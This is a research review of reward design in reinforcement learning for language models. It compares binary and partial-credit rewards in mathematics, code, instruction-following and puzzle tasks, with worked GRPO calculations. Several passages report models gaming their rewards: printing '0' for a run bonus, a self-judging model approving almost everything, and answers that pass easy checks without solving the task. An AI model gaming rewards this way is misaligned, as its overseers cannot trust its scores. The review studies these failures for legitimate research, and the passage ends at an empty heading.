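### Extra reward terms in mathematics and physics

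A mathematics answer usually has no test suite to pass in part, so designers who want a graded reward have to build it from other things. Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, compared such a reward with a nearly binary one on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The "hard" reward paid 1 for the right answer plus a bonus of about 0.2 for using the required tags, capped at 1. The "continuous" reward was a weighted sum of four parts:

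- how close the number was to the right one
- how probable the model found its own text
- the length of the reasoning, with credit for step words and mathematical symbols
- whether the reasoning and the answer agreed

Two hybrids shifted gradually from one reward to the other between steps 50 and 150.

After 200 steps, Qwen3-4B scored 40% with the hard reward, 28% with the continuous one and 33% with each of the two hybrids. Its average reward was higher with the continuous reward (0.59) than with the hard one (0.29), even though it gave fewer correct answers. The model quickly improved on the easy parts of the continuous reward, such as the probability of its own text, while correctness improved more slowly.

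This failure is plausible, but the experiment was very small. Sahoo trained only LoRA adapters (small sets of extra parameters added to a frozen model), using four rollouts of one problem at each step. Each run used 800 rollouts in total, about a thousandth of the number in a pass-rate run. Sahoo used only one random seed and tested on 100 problems. With so few test problems, the 12-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points.

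The scores are also strangely low. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports 67.5% for the untrained base version of Qwen3-4B on MATH500, a set of much harder competition problems. A score of 40% on grade-school problems suggests that something other than mathematical ability, such as cut-off answers, lowered the result. In the results table, the hard reward had the best accuracy and the continuous reward had the highest stability score, which does not support the abstract's claim that hybrids improve convergence speed and stability.

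Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, ran a larger comparison with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an 8B model that reads text and images. The training set had 2,268 physics problems, and each step used 96 of them with 16 rollouts apiece. The binary reward paid 1 for a correct final answer. The graded reward added up five parts:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 1 |
| Answer placed in a box | 0.10 |
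| Recognizable physical units | 0.15 |
| A fraction that algebra software can read | 0.20 |
| Violation of energy or momentum conservation | −0.25 |

The total could not exceed 1. After 60 steps, the scores on four sets of open-ended problems, with another language model as the judge, were:

| Test | Before training | Binary | Five-part |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9 | 32.2 | 23.3 |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 39.3 | 45.4 | 40.5 |
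| PhysOlym-A | 8.0 | 25.6 | 19.2 |
| PhysUniBench, open-ended | 35.3 | 37.0 | 37.7 |

On multiple-choice questions the five-part reward was ahead by at most 0.6 points.

These figures all come from a single seed. Yang repeated the binary recipe with two other seeds, and both scored roughly 11 points higher on PhysReason than the seed in the table. Two runs of the same recipe can therefore differ by more than the 8.9 points between the two rewards on that test. The gaps on PhysOlym-A (6.4 points) and OlympiadBench (4.9) are more convincing, because the three binary runs had standard deviations of only 1.7 and 1.5 points there. This assumes that the five-part reward varies about as little, which nobody has checked.

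Yang offers two reasons for the binary reward's advantage. The first is dilution. Differences in the bonus terms widen the spread of rewards within a group, and dividing by a larger standard deviation shrinks the advantage of a correct answer. If a share p of the group is correct and the bonuses spread over a range of width 0.45, the advantage of a correct answer is roughly

(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p) + 0.45²/12)

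Without the bonuses, the second term under the root disappears. Adding them lowers the advantage from 1.00 to 0.97 at p = 0.5, and from 3.87 to 3.41 when one answer in 16 is correct. These reductions are small and seem unlikely to explain a six-point drop on their own.

The more persuasive reason is that correct answers already earn the maximum, so the bonuses can only rank the wrong answers, and they do so by appearance. Yang found that the five-part reward changed the order of 14.3% of the pairs within groups, and 87% of the changes were among wrong answers. In one worked example, four of eight rollouts give the right answer, 19.6 newtons. A fifth answers 42.0 with tidy units and fractions and earns 0.45, while a sixth answers 19.8, just outside the 1% tolerance, and earns 0.25. The other two earn 0.30 and 0. By the GRPO formula, the answer of 42.0 gets an advantage of −0.45 and the answer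 of 19.8 gets −0.96. (Yang's figures are slightly different and do not follow from the stated rewards.) Under the binary reward, both would get −1.

However, this test leaves out the problems where partial credit can help most. Before training, Yang removed the problems that the model always or never solved, about 22% of the total, so a binary reward already worked on the rest.

Some smaller comparisons also favour strict rewards. In *Agnostics*, the plainest case, a reward of 0.2 for any program that ran taught a model to print "0". *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025) reports that a 7B model learned to call software tools more accurately when only a fully correct call earned a reward than when the reasoning format and the function name each earned 0.2. In *SAIL-RL* (2025), which trains models on questions with images, yes-or-no scores gave results 3.2 points better on average than scores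 on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge model gave the scores, so the scale may have done worse because the judge used it inconsistently.

### Where graded rewards won

Graded rewards have a clear advantage when the binary reward is almost always zero. *SWE-RL* (2025) trained a 70B Llama model to repair real software, for 1,600 steps of 32 problems with 16 rollouts each. The graded reward was the textual similarity, from 0 to 1, between the model's patch and the developers' patch. The binary reward required the two to be identical. Programmers can fix a bug in many ways, so identical patches hardly ever occurred, and the average binary reward was still about zero at the end of training. The graded run repaired more bugs. But this result is stronger evidence against exact matching than against binary rewards in general, because a reward for passing the project's own tests would also be binary and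 would accept any fix that works.

Something similar may explain the large gap in *Option-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to write code for software development kits they have not seen before. Averaged over 12 kits, pass@1 was 34.2% with a binary reward alone and 61.4% with a layered execution reward plus terms for quality and consistency. With the layered execution reward but none of the method's other additions, it was 52.7%, so most of the gain probably comes from the layers.

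In some tasks, an answer can be nearly right. *T2I-Eval-R1* (2025) trains models to judge computer-generated images. When the model had to give a score on a scale, replacing a graded reward with a binary one noticeably lowered performance on every benchmark. The gap was smaller when the model only had to pick the better of two images. A score of 7 is nearly right if the reference is 8, whereas a program that passes 84% of its tests may be far from working.

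The more interesting wins for graded rewards are on tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. In Wang and colleagues' Codeforces results, the plain pass rate also did worse than a binary reward, but their full method, which reweights tests and adds a separate reward for full correctness, beat the binary reward by 8.8 points. Not all of that gain comes from partial credit, because the method also gives a smaller reward when the model needs more attempts. Removing partial credit lowered the score from 40.4% to 34.7%, so it accounts for about 5.8 points of the gain.

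The weighting of tests matters because the update reinforces programs that score above their group's average and suppresses those that score below it. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a problem has 100 easy tests, each passed by 95% of programs, and one hard test, passed by 20%. One program passes the hard test and 90 of the easy ones. If each test's weight depends only on its difficulty, this program scores 14.17 against a group average of 14.38, so the update suppresses it. If the weights also account for the number of easy tests, it scores 0.81 against an average of 0.28, and the update reinforces it.

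Reweighting worked here but made no difference for Li and colleagues, perhaps because they sorted the tests into three levels before training, using other models' results, while Wang and colleagues recalculated the weights from each new group. A bigger difference may be that the 40.4% comes from a setting where the model gets up to four attempts at each problem and sees the test results between attempts. Each attempt then receives its own partial credit, which can show which revision made progress. With a single attempt, as in the pass-rate experiment, the full method beat the binary reward by only 1.26 points on average over six benchmarks. Wang and colleagues also repeated their main comparison with Qwen3-4B and found an average gain of 3.5 points, but they do not report repeated seeds for either model.

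In mathematics, Tao and colleagues found a way to grade answers without letting a wrong one overtake a right one. A rule-based checker first divides the group into right and wrong answers. A reward model then scores them all, and within each division the scores are rescaled to a number s between 0 and 1. The reward is

- −α + 2αs for a wrong answer
- 1 − β + 2βs for a right answer

With α and β both at 0.05, for example, wrong answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and right answers between 0.95 and 1.05. In a group that contains both, the grading makes little difference. But if every answer is wrong, GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales the tiny differences up to full-sized advantages, and the update depends entirely on the reward model's ranking.

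Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on worked examples and then on 2,000 problems. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, the model scored 58.3% with the checker alone, 56.4% with the reward model alone and 62.0% with the combination. An 8B model from another family scored 37.6% with the checker and 40.1% with the combination. Grading only the wrong answers gave the 4B model 61.4%, so most of the benefit came from grading those answers. Blending the two scores without separating right answers from wrong ones tended to make training unstable.

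Some of that benefit may come from compensating for checker errors rather than from partial credit. Rule-based checkers reject some correct answers because of how they are written, and the reward model can score those answers higher than wrong ones. The evidence is also limited because the eight seeds behind each benchmark score are repeated samples from one trained model, not repeated training runs.

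## Partial credit when an answer must meet several requirements

Many tasks set several requirements. For example, a user may ask for a product description that stays under 100 words, states the price and avoids exclamation marks. A description that meets only two of these requirements has still failed. An all-or-nothing (binary) reward is 1 if the answer meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. A partial-credit reward is the share of requirements met, like the pass rate for unit tests. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) notes that both rewards cause difficulties.

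In the programming experiments, partial credit often reinforced the wrong programs. It can also hinder training even when it ranks every answer correctly, because how quickly an answer gains probability depends on how often the model already gives it.

### Common answers grow faster than rare ones

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a very simple model that faces a single prompt and chooses from a fixed list of answers. Each answer y has a score z(y), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

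π(y) = exp(z(y)) / (sum of exp(z) over all answers)

If the answers are unrelated, so that training on one does not directly change the score of another, the scores change at the rate

growth of z(y) = π(y) × A(y)

where the advantage A(y) is the answer's reward minus the model's current average reward. The probability appears because training can reinforce only what the model writes. An answer that makes up half of all rollouts receives half of all the pushes.

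In their simulation, the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8, and three bad answers −1 each. In one version the model starts by giving the best answer 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50% and each bad one 15%. The average reward is then 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.45 = 0, and the formula gives:

| Answer | Probability | Advantage | Growth of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
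| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Each bad one | 0.15 | −1.0 | −0.15 |

The mediocre answer's score grows eight times as fast as the best answer's, despite its smaller advantage. The best answer loses probability at first. Probabilities must add up to 1, so an answer gains probability only if its score grows faster than the probability-weighted average score, which here grows at 0.135.

In the simulation, the model therefore moved towards the mediocre answer and stayed there for a long time before it found the best one. The delay was longer when the best answer was rarer at the start. When Shang and colleagues changed the mediocre answer's reward from 0.8 to −1, the model moved straight to the best answer. This explains their title, because a reward of −1 is an error if the mediocre answer really deserves 0.8, yet it speeds up learning. For a task where only full correctness counts, however,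 the true reward of an incomplete answer is 0, so partial credit is the error, and it can slow learning down.

### Why escape is slow

Suppose the model now gives the mediocre answer almost every time and the best one with a small probability ε. The average reward is close to 0.8, so the best answer has an advantage of only about 0.2. Because the model also rarely writes it, ε grows slowly, at a rate of about 0.4ε². Escaping the mediocre answer therefore takes roughly 2.5/ε units of time, which is 2,500 if ε starts at one in a thousand and 25,000 if it starts at one in ten thousand.

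*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) rewards a safe fallback answer less than a success but more than an error. The results depended heavily on the starting model and the size of the rewards. The paper also proves that the update shrinks in proportion to the probability left on other outcomes, so a model that always falls back gets almost no push towards success. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) points out that escaping such a state can take exponentially long even when the updates have no sampling noise. It proposes leaving the reward unchanged and adjusting each term of the update according to the advantage multiplied by how surprising the answer was, so that rare successes count for more.

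Shang and colleagues turn the stalling into a theorem. It assumes one prompt, a softmax model, unrelated answers, and exact gradients followed in very small steps. It also assumes that all the bad answers earn the same reward, zero or less. Let p be the starting probability of the best answer. If p is small enough, the time needed to get close to the best possible reward is

- at least a constant × p^(−14/13) when the mediocre answer earns its middling reward
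- at most another constant × p^(−1) when it earns as little as the bad answers

As p shrinks, the gap between these two times grows without limit.

The theorem gives a weak bound and applies only under extreme starting conditions. The two exponents are nearly equal, so the guaranteed ratio between the times grows only as p^(−1/13). For that ratio to grow tenfold, p would have to shrink by a factor of ten trillion, though the real ratio may be larger, since these are only bounds. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the mediocre answer must start above 90% and the best answer below about one in a million. The simulation starts at a much milder 50% and 5%, so it is separate evidence that stalling also happens outside the theorem's conditions. Shang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they replaced exact gradients with sampled answers.

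### When the mediocre answer resembles the best one

Answers from a language model are rarely unrelated. Training it to write one correct sentence usually makes similar sentences more likely too. In the simple model, each answer has a list of numbers φ(y), its features, and the score of the best answer changes at the rate

π(best) A(best) ‖φ(best)‖² + π(med) A(med) ⟨φ(best), φ(med)⟩

plus similar terms for the bad answers, which are zero if those are unrelated to the best one. The bracket ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. It is positive when reinforcing the mediocre answer also helps the best one, and negative when it hurts.

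Shang and colleagues tested this with the same rewards and the same 5% and 50% starting probabilities, but with inner products of 0, about −1.06 and about +1.06. They also gave the best answer a longer feature vector, with ‖φ(best)‖² = 2.25. At the start, the best answer's own contribution is 0.11, and the mediocre answer adds 0.42 if the inner product is positive or subtracts 0.42 if it is negative. The model stalled for longer with a negative inner product than with an inner product of 0. With a positive one, it still shifted mildly toward the mediocre answer but then learned the best one.

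They also prove stronger results for both cases. If the inner product is negative, the model never reaches the best answer from some starting points, even though some parameter settings would produce it almost every time. If the two answers are similar enough, partial credit can be necessary, because punishing the mediocre answer also makes the best answer less likely, and the model never learns to prefer the best answer.

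Partial credit is most useful when an incomplete answer is a step towards a complete one. A program with one small bug is probably such a step, while a slow program that needs a different algorithm may not be. In a probe of contest programs, Li and colleagues measured this kind of similarity in a real model and found it almost unrelated to the pass rate.

### Pairs of constraints on a real model

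To see whether stalling occurs in a language model, Shang and colleagues used IFBench, a set of writing constraints that a program can check. They added the same two constraints to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts, then trained Qwen3-1.7B, with its thinking mode off, using GRPO with 16 prompts per step and 96 rollouts per prompt. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, or about 1.5 million answers. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

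One pair of constraints required the response to start with a verb and each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. At the start of training, the model was much more likely to meet one of these constraints than the other. It learned only the easier one with partial credit, but could learn both with the binary reward. Another pair required exactly 13 numbers and each word on a new line. The model met these two about equally often at the start, and both rewards worked well.

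The pattern was the same for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct. The uneven pair of requirements for the Llama model was to use at least five pronouns and to start each sentence with the last word of the previous one.

Partial credit can favor half-right answers more strongly when one constraint is much easier than the other. Suppose a language model meets both constraints 1% of the time, and treat each kind of answer as a single answer in the simple model. If the language model meets each constraint 10% of the time independently, then under partial credit each kind of half-right answer grows four times as fast as the fully right one. If it meets the easy constraint 50% of the time and the hard one 2%, answers that meet only the easy constraint grow 16 times as fast as the fully right one.

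Under GRPO, once every answer meets the easy constraint, the rewards in a group are 0.5 and 1, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1. The smaller gap between the rewards therefore cannot explain why the model stayed stuck. More likely, answers that met both constraints had become too rare for the model to sample.

With the binary reward, the model learned both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Results varied even when Shang and colleagues fixed the random seed, because calculations on graphics processors are not perfectly repeatable. When answers rarely meet both constraints, a run depends on a few lucky successes early on. A single success among 96 rollouts gets a GRPO advantage of almost 10, so one or two may be enough to start the learning. Someone who needs both constraints would still do better with a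 reward that works half the time than with one that repeatedly leaves the model stuck on the easy constraint, though they might need more than one run.

The appendix contains two exceptions, again with Qwen3-1.7B and pairs that were uneven at the start. One pair asked for every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list. The other asked for an opening verb and a count from 10 to 50 that prints only multiples of seven. With partial credit, the model quickly learned both constraints in each pair, but with the binary reward it learned only one of the pairs. Failure was most common when the model almost never met both constraints at the start.

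These experiments show that stalling can happen but not how often. Shang and colleagues tried several pairs for each model and reported those with representative behaviour. All prompts in a run shared one pair, which made them far more uniform than ordinary training data. They measured success rates on the training prompts.

### Checklists with an imperfect judge

Shang and colleagues could check their constraints with a program. Where no program exists, another language model often has to judge whether an answer meets each requirement. Partial credit then has an advantage that their theory leaves out, because judging each requirement separately may be more reliable than judging the whole answer at once.

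Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, had DeepSeek-R1 turn each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, usually five to eight. A judge model answered each question separately, and the reward was based on the share of yes answers. They trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GRPO for 500 steps of 256 rollouts in groups of eight. The test was IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check. For comparison, the same judges gave a single yes or no for the whole answer:

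| Judge | Before training | Checklist | Single judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.89 | 84.20 | 80.80 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73.89 | 85.00 | 85.58 |

Checklists gave large gains with both judges, but they beat the single judgement only with the smaller judge, by 3.4 points. With the larger judge they were 0.6 points behind. This suggests that the checklist helps mainly by making up for a weak judge. However, each setting has only one reported run, chosen as the best of several learning rates.

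Dash and colleagues explain the benefit through noise. If the judge's errors on K questions are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K), so more questions give a steadier reward. Splitting the judgement also made the judges more accurate. The 20B judge accepted only 48% of fully correct answers when it judged them whole, but it recognized 87% of the individual requirements that an answer met. The cost is that incomplete answers earn something. For an incorrect answer, let Δ be the share of requirements that it meets. Their condition for the checklist to bring the average update closer to the ideal one is

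α′Δ ≤ q′ − q

where q is the share of bad answers that the judge correctly rejects, q′ is the same for single requirements, and α′ measures how well the judge tells met requirements from unmet ones. For the 20B judge, α′ is 0.590 and q′ − q is 0.055, so Δ can be at most 0.09. An answer that meets one of two requirements has a Δ of 0.5 and fails by a wide margin. Dash and colleagues report that the condition holds for 81.5% of answers, but with these numbers almost all of those must be answers that met every requirement or none. The theory therefore supports splitting up the judgement more than it supports paying for incomplete answers.

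A designer can check each requirement separately and still reward only answers that pass every check. *AdvancedIF* (2025) tests this all-or-nothing reward on instructions that come with a list of criteria. It scored 58.1, compared with 53.6 for rewarding the share of criteria met and 55.7 for an equal mix of the two. The paper suggests that the strict reward encouraged the model to meet every criterion, and that errors in judging single criteria may have added noise to the partial scores. But judging errors also affect the all-or-nothing reward. If a judge recognizes 87% of met requirements and its errors are independent, a perfect answer passes all three of three checks about 67% of the time, but all seven of seven only about 39% of the time.

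Results also depend on the checklist questions and the judge. After 200 steps with the 20B judge, Command R7B scored 75.07 with checklists it had written before training, 82.41 with DeepSeek-R1's, and 85.90 with the true list of requirements. When the model judged its own answers during training without safeguards, it learned to approve almost everything, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 within 400 steps. With labelled examples and a penalty for unjustified approval, a self-judging run reached 77.02 after 100 steps.

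*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) also reports gains from partial credit. Training Qwen2.5-7B with a list of criteria gave better results on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, than training it with either a 0-or-1 outcome reward or a single graded score. Most answers earned nothing under the 0-or-1 reward, so many groups of answers provided no training signal.

### Several required parts in one output

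Sometimes one output must contain several parts. Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *SEVA*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decide whether a source document supports a claim. It also has to match parts of the claim to the source, explain its reasoning in steps, state its confidence and, if it rejects the claim, name the type of error and suggest a correction. The reward was

0.10 × format + 0.30 × matching + 0.30 × reasoning + 0.15 × verdict + 0.15 × diagnosis

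plus a small term that rewards confidence in correct verdicts and penalizes it in wrong ones. After learning from 4,992 worked examples, the model trained with GRPO for about 350 steps, in groups of eight. On 1,590 test claims, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances the two verdicts) rose from 64.9 to 69.0, and the share of outputs in a valid format rose from 72% to 100%. With a binary reward for the verdict alone, Yuan and colleagues report no improvement, giving the F1 score only as "<65".

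The three process terms (format, matching and reasoning) carry 70% of the reward weight in the main version. Raising their share to 90% gave an F1 of 67.2, while lowering it gave 68.1 at 50% and 66.8 at 30%.

Yuan and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that binary rewards make the update vanish when an output has several parts. The model earned the binary reward about 37% of the time at the start, and at that rate about 97% of groups of eight would contain both successes and failures. A group with three successes should produce GRPO advantages of about 1.29 and −0.77, but they report a range of only −0.15 to 0.12 at the start of the binary run. Something else in that run may have weakened the updates. The binary reward also did not measure the quality of matching or reasoning, so it is unsurprising that these did not improve.

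The quality scores need care too, because they mostly measure form. An output earns 60% of the matching score for filling in the two text fields, and most of the reasoning score for including explanations and quotations that meet a minimum length. The scores don't measure whether the match or the reasoning is right.

A well-formed output with the wrong verdict earned about 0.63, while a correct verdict with poor reasoning earned about 0.28. The verdicts improved despite this incentive to settle for well-formed but wrong outputs, probably because correct verdicts were never rare. The form scores levelled off after about 150 steps, and once every output in a group earns nearly the same for form, that part of the reward cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. Differences in the verdict then decide most of the update. F1 kept rising until the end of training, although the model improved only on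 unsupported claims. It correctly rejected 74.6% of them, up from 61.5%, but accepted only 64.1% of supported claims, down from 68.2%.

### How likely full success is, and how uneven the requirements are

*TRACE* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, recommends a compromise for requirements that must be met together:

reward = α × (product of the parts) + (1 − α) × (weighted sum of the parts)

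The equal mix in *AdvancedIF* is the case α = 0.5 with equal weights. With a larger α, incomplete answers receive only a small reward, which matters in groups that contain a full success. For example, among eight answers to a prompt with two requirements, one might meet both, four might meet one and three might meet none. If a half-right answer gets a reward of 0.5, its GRPO advantage is +0.38, and the update makes it more likely. If it gets 0.1 (α = 0.8), its advantage is −0.24, and the update makes it less likely. In a group without a full success, the two rewards have the same effect because GRPO divides out the scale. The small reward therefore provides a learning signal when no answer is complete, and stops favouring half-right answers once complete ones appear often enough. It can still cause training to stall while full successes remain rare.

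Before training, a developer can sample answers and count how often the model meets all the requirements together and each one separately. If it often meets them all, as in SEVA, training with partial credit has little risk of stalling, since full successes soon raise the average reward above what an incomplete answer earns. Partial credit also tends to work if full success is rare but the model meets each requirement about equally often. The risk is greatest when full success is rare and one requirement is much easier than the others. A binary reward is then the better first choice, as long as the model succeeds often enough to learn from it. In the IFBench runs, a success rate of one in 1,000 would give about 1.5 full successes per step, while one in 100,000 would give one every 65 steps. At rates that low, the model may never start learning from a binary reward, and partial credit may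 be the only usable signal.

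## Training on problems the model never solves

Under a binary reward, a problem on which every rollout fails produces no update, so repeating it does not help by itself. The model can begin to learn from it only after a lucky success, or after training on other problems has made a success possible.

The number of problems a model never solves depends on the model and the data. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts on 147 of 2,000 competition mathematics problems, about 7%, and most of these gave no signal at any point in training. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report a much higher share. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of the problems in the DAPO-Math-17K collection, with 32 attempts at each.

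A model may still be able to solve a problem it has failed many times. After 128 failures, its true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% (at 95% confidence), and at that rate nearly a third of groups of 16 attempts would contain a success. Length limits can also make a problem look harder than it is. Qu and colleagues let the model write up to 32,000 tokens when they selected hard problems, because a problem that the model fails only due to cut-off answers is usually easy to train on, since the model learns to shorten its reasoning.

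The two main remedies are to give partial credit and to add easier problems, in the hope that what the model learns from the easier problems carries over to the ones it never solves.

### A puzzle language that no model had seen

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tried both remedies on a task designed to be new. The task comes from DELTA, their collection of synthetic programming problems, and is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues turned the game into a small programming language with two kinds of node. A *puller* removes the colour at the front of the tape and uses it to choose the robot's next step. A *painter* adds a colour to the end. The researchers invented the syntax, so it could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data.

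Most of the experiments used the HAS family of problems, with 742 for training and 100 for testing. Each asks for a factory that accepts a tape only if it contains a given run of colours, such as blue, red, red, red. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, had a 0% success rate even with 128 attempts per problem. In one failed attempt, it sensibly planned a set of states to track how much of the pattern had appeared, but its program rejected any tape that did not begin with blue.

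Sun and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO, using 48 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, or 768 programs. They compared three rewards:

| Reward | Outcome on HAS |
|---|---|
| Binary throughout | No progress |
| Pass rate throughout | Pass rate levels off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct |
| Pass rate for about 100 steps, then binary | Under 1% fully correct for about 450 more steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

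The final model solved the whole family of problems. On the blue, red, red, red problem, it wrote a program that returned to the correct earlier state after a mismatch, which the untrained model had failed to do.

Training for 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 H100 GPUs, so the flat stretch alone lasted about 32 hours. During that time, little on the accuracy curve suggested that the run would succeed.

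### Why the rise came late and fast

The warm-up seems to have made success on HAS very rare instead of practically impossible, though it did not teach the model to solve the problem. If one program in 10,000 is correct, a run that samples 768 programs per step produces a success about once every 13 steps, or about 35 times in 450 steps. Under GRPO, a single success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, so each one strongly affects the update.

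In the simple softmax model from the previous section, the probability ε of a rare correct answer grows in proportion to ε², which would make progress look flat for a long time. If T is the time at which the growth would become explosive, then

ε(t) = ε₀ / (1 − t/T)

If ε starts at one in 10,000, it takes half of T to reach two in 10,000, 90% of T to reach one in 1,000, and 99% of T to reach 1%. Self-reinforcing growth of this kind looks like a plateau followed by a jump, even though the underlying process never changes abruptly. Real training is more complicated, since a success on one HAS problem probably helps with the other 741. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that similar plateaus occur in an idealized model trained on short and long problems together.

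Sun and colleagues call the jump *grokking*, a word earlier researchers used for small networks that memorize their training examples and only much later begin to generalize. In the Manufactoria runs, success on the training problems themselves stays near zero and then jumps, so the two resemble each other mainly in the shape of the curve.

The pass-rate reward alone did not produce the same rise, probably because it also reinforces wrong programs that pass more tests than their group's average. Suppose that in a group of 16, one program passes every test, seven pass 90% and eight pass half. The correct program then gets a GRPO advantage of only 1.42, and each of the seven gets 0.93. On HAS, a factory that rejects every tape passes every test where rejection is correct, so it gets part of the reward without checking for the pattern.

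Other runs suggest that the jump does not depend on the warm-up. The same 4B model learned to write programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside moving polygons. It could already solve a few of these problems, so Sun and colleagues trained it on 6,000 of them with the binary reward from the start. The success rate stayed near zero until about step 200 and then jumped to about 70%. Nemotron-14B also showed a plateau and a jump on HAS.

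Sun and colleagues tried two ways to shorten the plateau. In the first, they saved successful programs and put up to three of them back into the group the next time the same problem came up. The jump came earlier, but the model then improved more slowly than in the ordinary run. In the second, they gave the model feedback on failed tests and let it continue its answer. The jump again came earlier, but training was less stable, and the model sometimes submitted the same wrong program again after receiving the feedback.

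All the training runs used the same random seed. If the plateau ends once enough lucky successes have accumulated, it could be much longer or shorter than 450 steps with another seed.

### A family that the warm-up did not unlock

In the PREPEND family, the factory must put given colours at the front of the tape, but painters can add colours only at the end. One solution is to paint a marker and the new colours at the end, move the original tape behind them one colour at a time, and then remove the marker. With the pass rate as the reward, the model's score rose a little and levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

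When the warm-up ends, a developer would struggle to tell this failure from the eventual success on HAS. Fewer than one HAS program in 10,000 was correct at that point, so a sample of 3,000 programs had more than a 74% chance of containing no correct ones. The partial score is not a reliable guide either, since it levelled off in both families.

### Which easier problems help

Sun and colleagues also tried to reach HAS through easier problems instead of partial credit. They first trained the model on 350 problems from three basic families, such as accepting a tape that starts with blue and red. They then split the experiment in two:

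- One branch trained on 560 REGEX problems, which ask whether the tape matches a repeating pattern of colours.
- The other trained on 535 COMPR problems, which treat the tape as a binary number and ask whether it is at least, say, 13.

Both branches were then trained on HAS. The model first trained on REGEX learned to solve nearly all of HAS, while the one first trained on COMPR stayed at a low success rate. REGEX and HAS both involve tracking a pattern along the tape, while COMPR involves arithmetic.

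The two bridging families are about equally difficult by the average scores of four popular language models, but they may not have been equally difficult for this 4B model. If it learned REGEX better than COMPR, that could explain part of the difference on HAS. Still, the result is a reason not to choose bridging problems by success rate alone.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found the same thing on a task whose difficulty they could set exactly. The model receives a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and must give the path from the centre to a named endpoint. In the hard version, ten branches leave the centre and each path has ten nodes. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could not solve any of these problems at the start of training. Each run lasted up to 1,000 steps or 24 hours on four H100s, with five rollouts per problem.

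Four algorithms failed, three of which have features meant to help when rewards are sparse:

- *Dr. GRPO* is a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.
- *VinePPO* scores each reasoning step by how much it raises the chance of success.
- *Progress Rewards* do the same, but another model, called the prover, completes the solutions.
- *Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning* rewards the model for getting at least one of several attempts right, which should encourage variety.

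The score that VinePPO gives to a step is

A(step) = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

where V is the share of fresh continuations from that point that reach the correct answer. Prakash and Buvanesh used three continuations for each estimate. If none ever succeeds, V is zero everywhere and so is every step's score. The reward looks dense because it assigns a number to each step, but all of its information comes from the same final check. A pass-rate reward is different in this respect, because individual unit tests can tell two failed programs apart.

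Prakash and Buvanesh tried to fix this problem with two stronger provers, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs and gave non-zero scores to about 50% and 60% of steps. The model still learned nothing useful and often filled its answers with repeated words or characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers' approach was too different from the model's own. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning failed because it puts very large weights on wrong answers when failure is almost certain, which also pushed the model into repetition. A stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model prevented this but produced no successes.

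These failures do not look like simple programming mistakes, because all four algorithms learned an easier version with three branches and three-node paths, where the model started at about 20%. Prakash and Buvanesh also ran the two step-level methods for about five times as long on the hard version to make up for their slower steps.

Mixing easier graphs into the training set, in equal proportion, worked with plain Dr. GRPO, but only for some graphs:

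| Easier graphs added | Hard task | Behaviour on the hard graphs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 branches, 5-node paths | Learned | Transfers from the easier graphs |
| 2 branches, 5-node paths | Not learned | Often explores only two branches before answering |
| 5 branches, 2-node paths | Not learned | No sign of backtracking |
| All three kinds | Learned | Transfers from the mixture |

With two-node paths, the endpoint is next to the centre, so the model can look up the answer without searching. With only two branches, it has to search, but only briefly. The five-by-five graphs are easier than the target but require the same method: follow a branch to its end, go back, and try another. The weaker of the two provers trained only on five-by-five graphs, so most of its 65% success rate on the hard graphs came from transfer.

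Prakash and Buvanesh recommend mixing in every available difficulty, since it may be unclear beforehand which one will transfer. This worked in their experiment with three kinds of easier graph, one of which was suitable. They used one small model and one artificial task, and they leave open whether the advice applies to mathematics or programming. They also did not test a graded reward of the kind that helped on HAS, such as the share of the path that is correct. Their result shows that easier problems can succeed where several algorithmic changes fail, but not how easier problems compare with partial credit in general.

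### When easier problems get in the way

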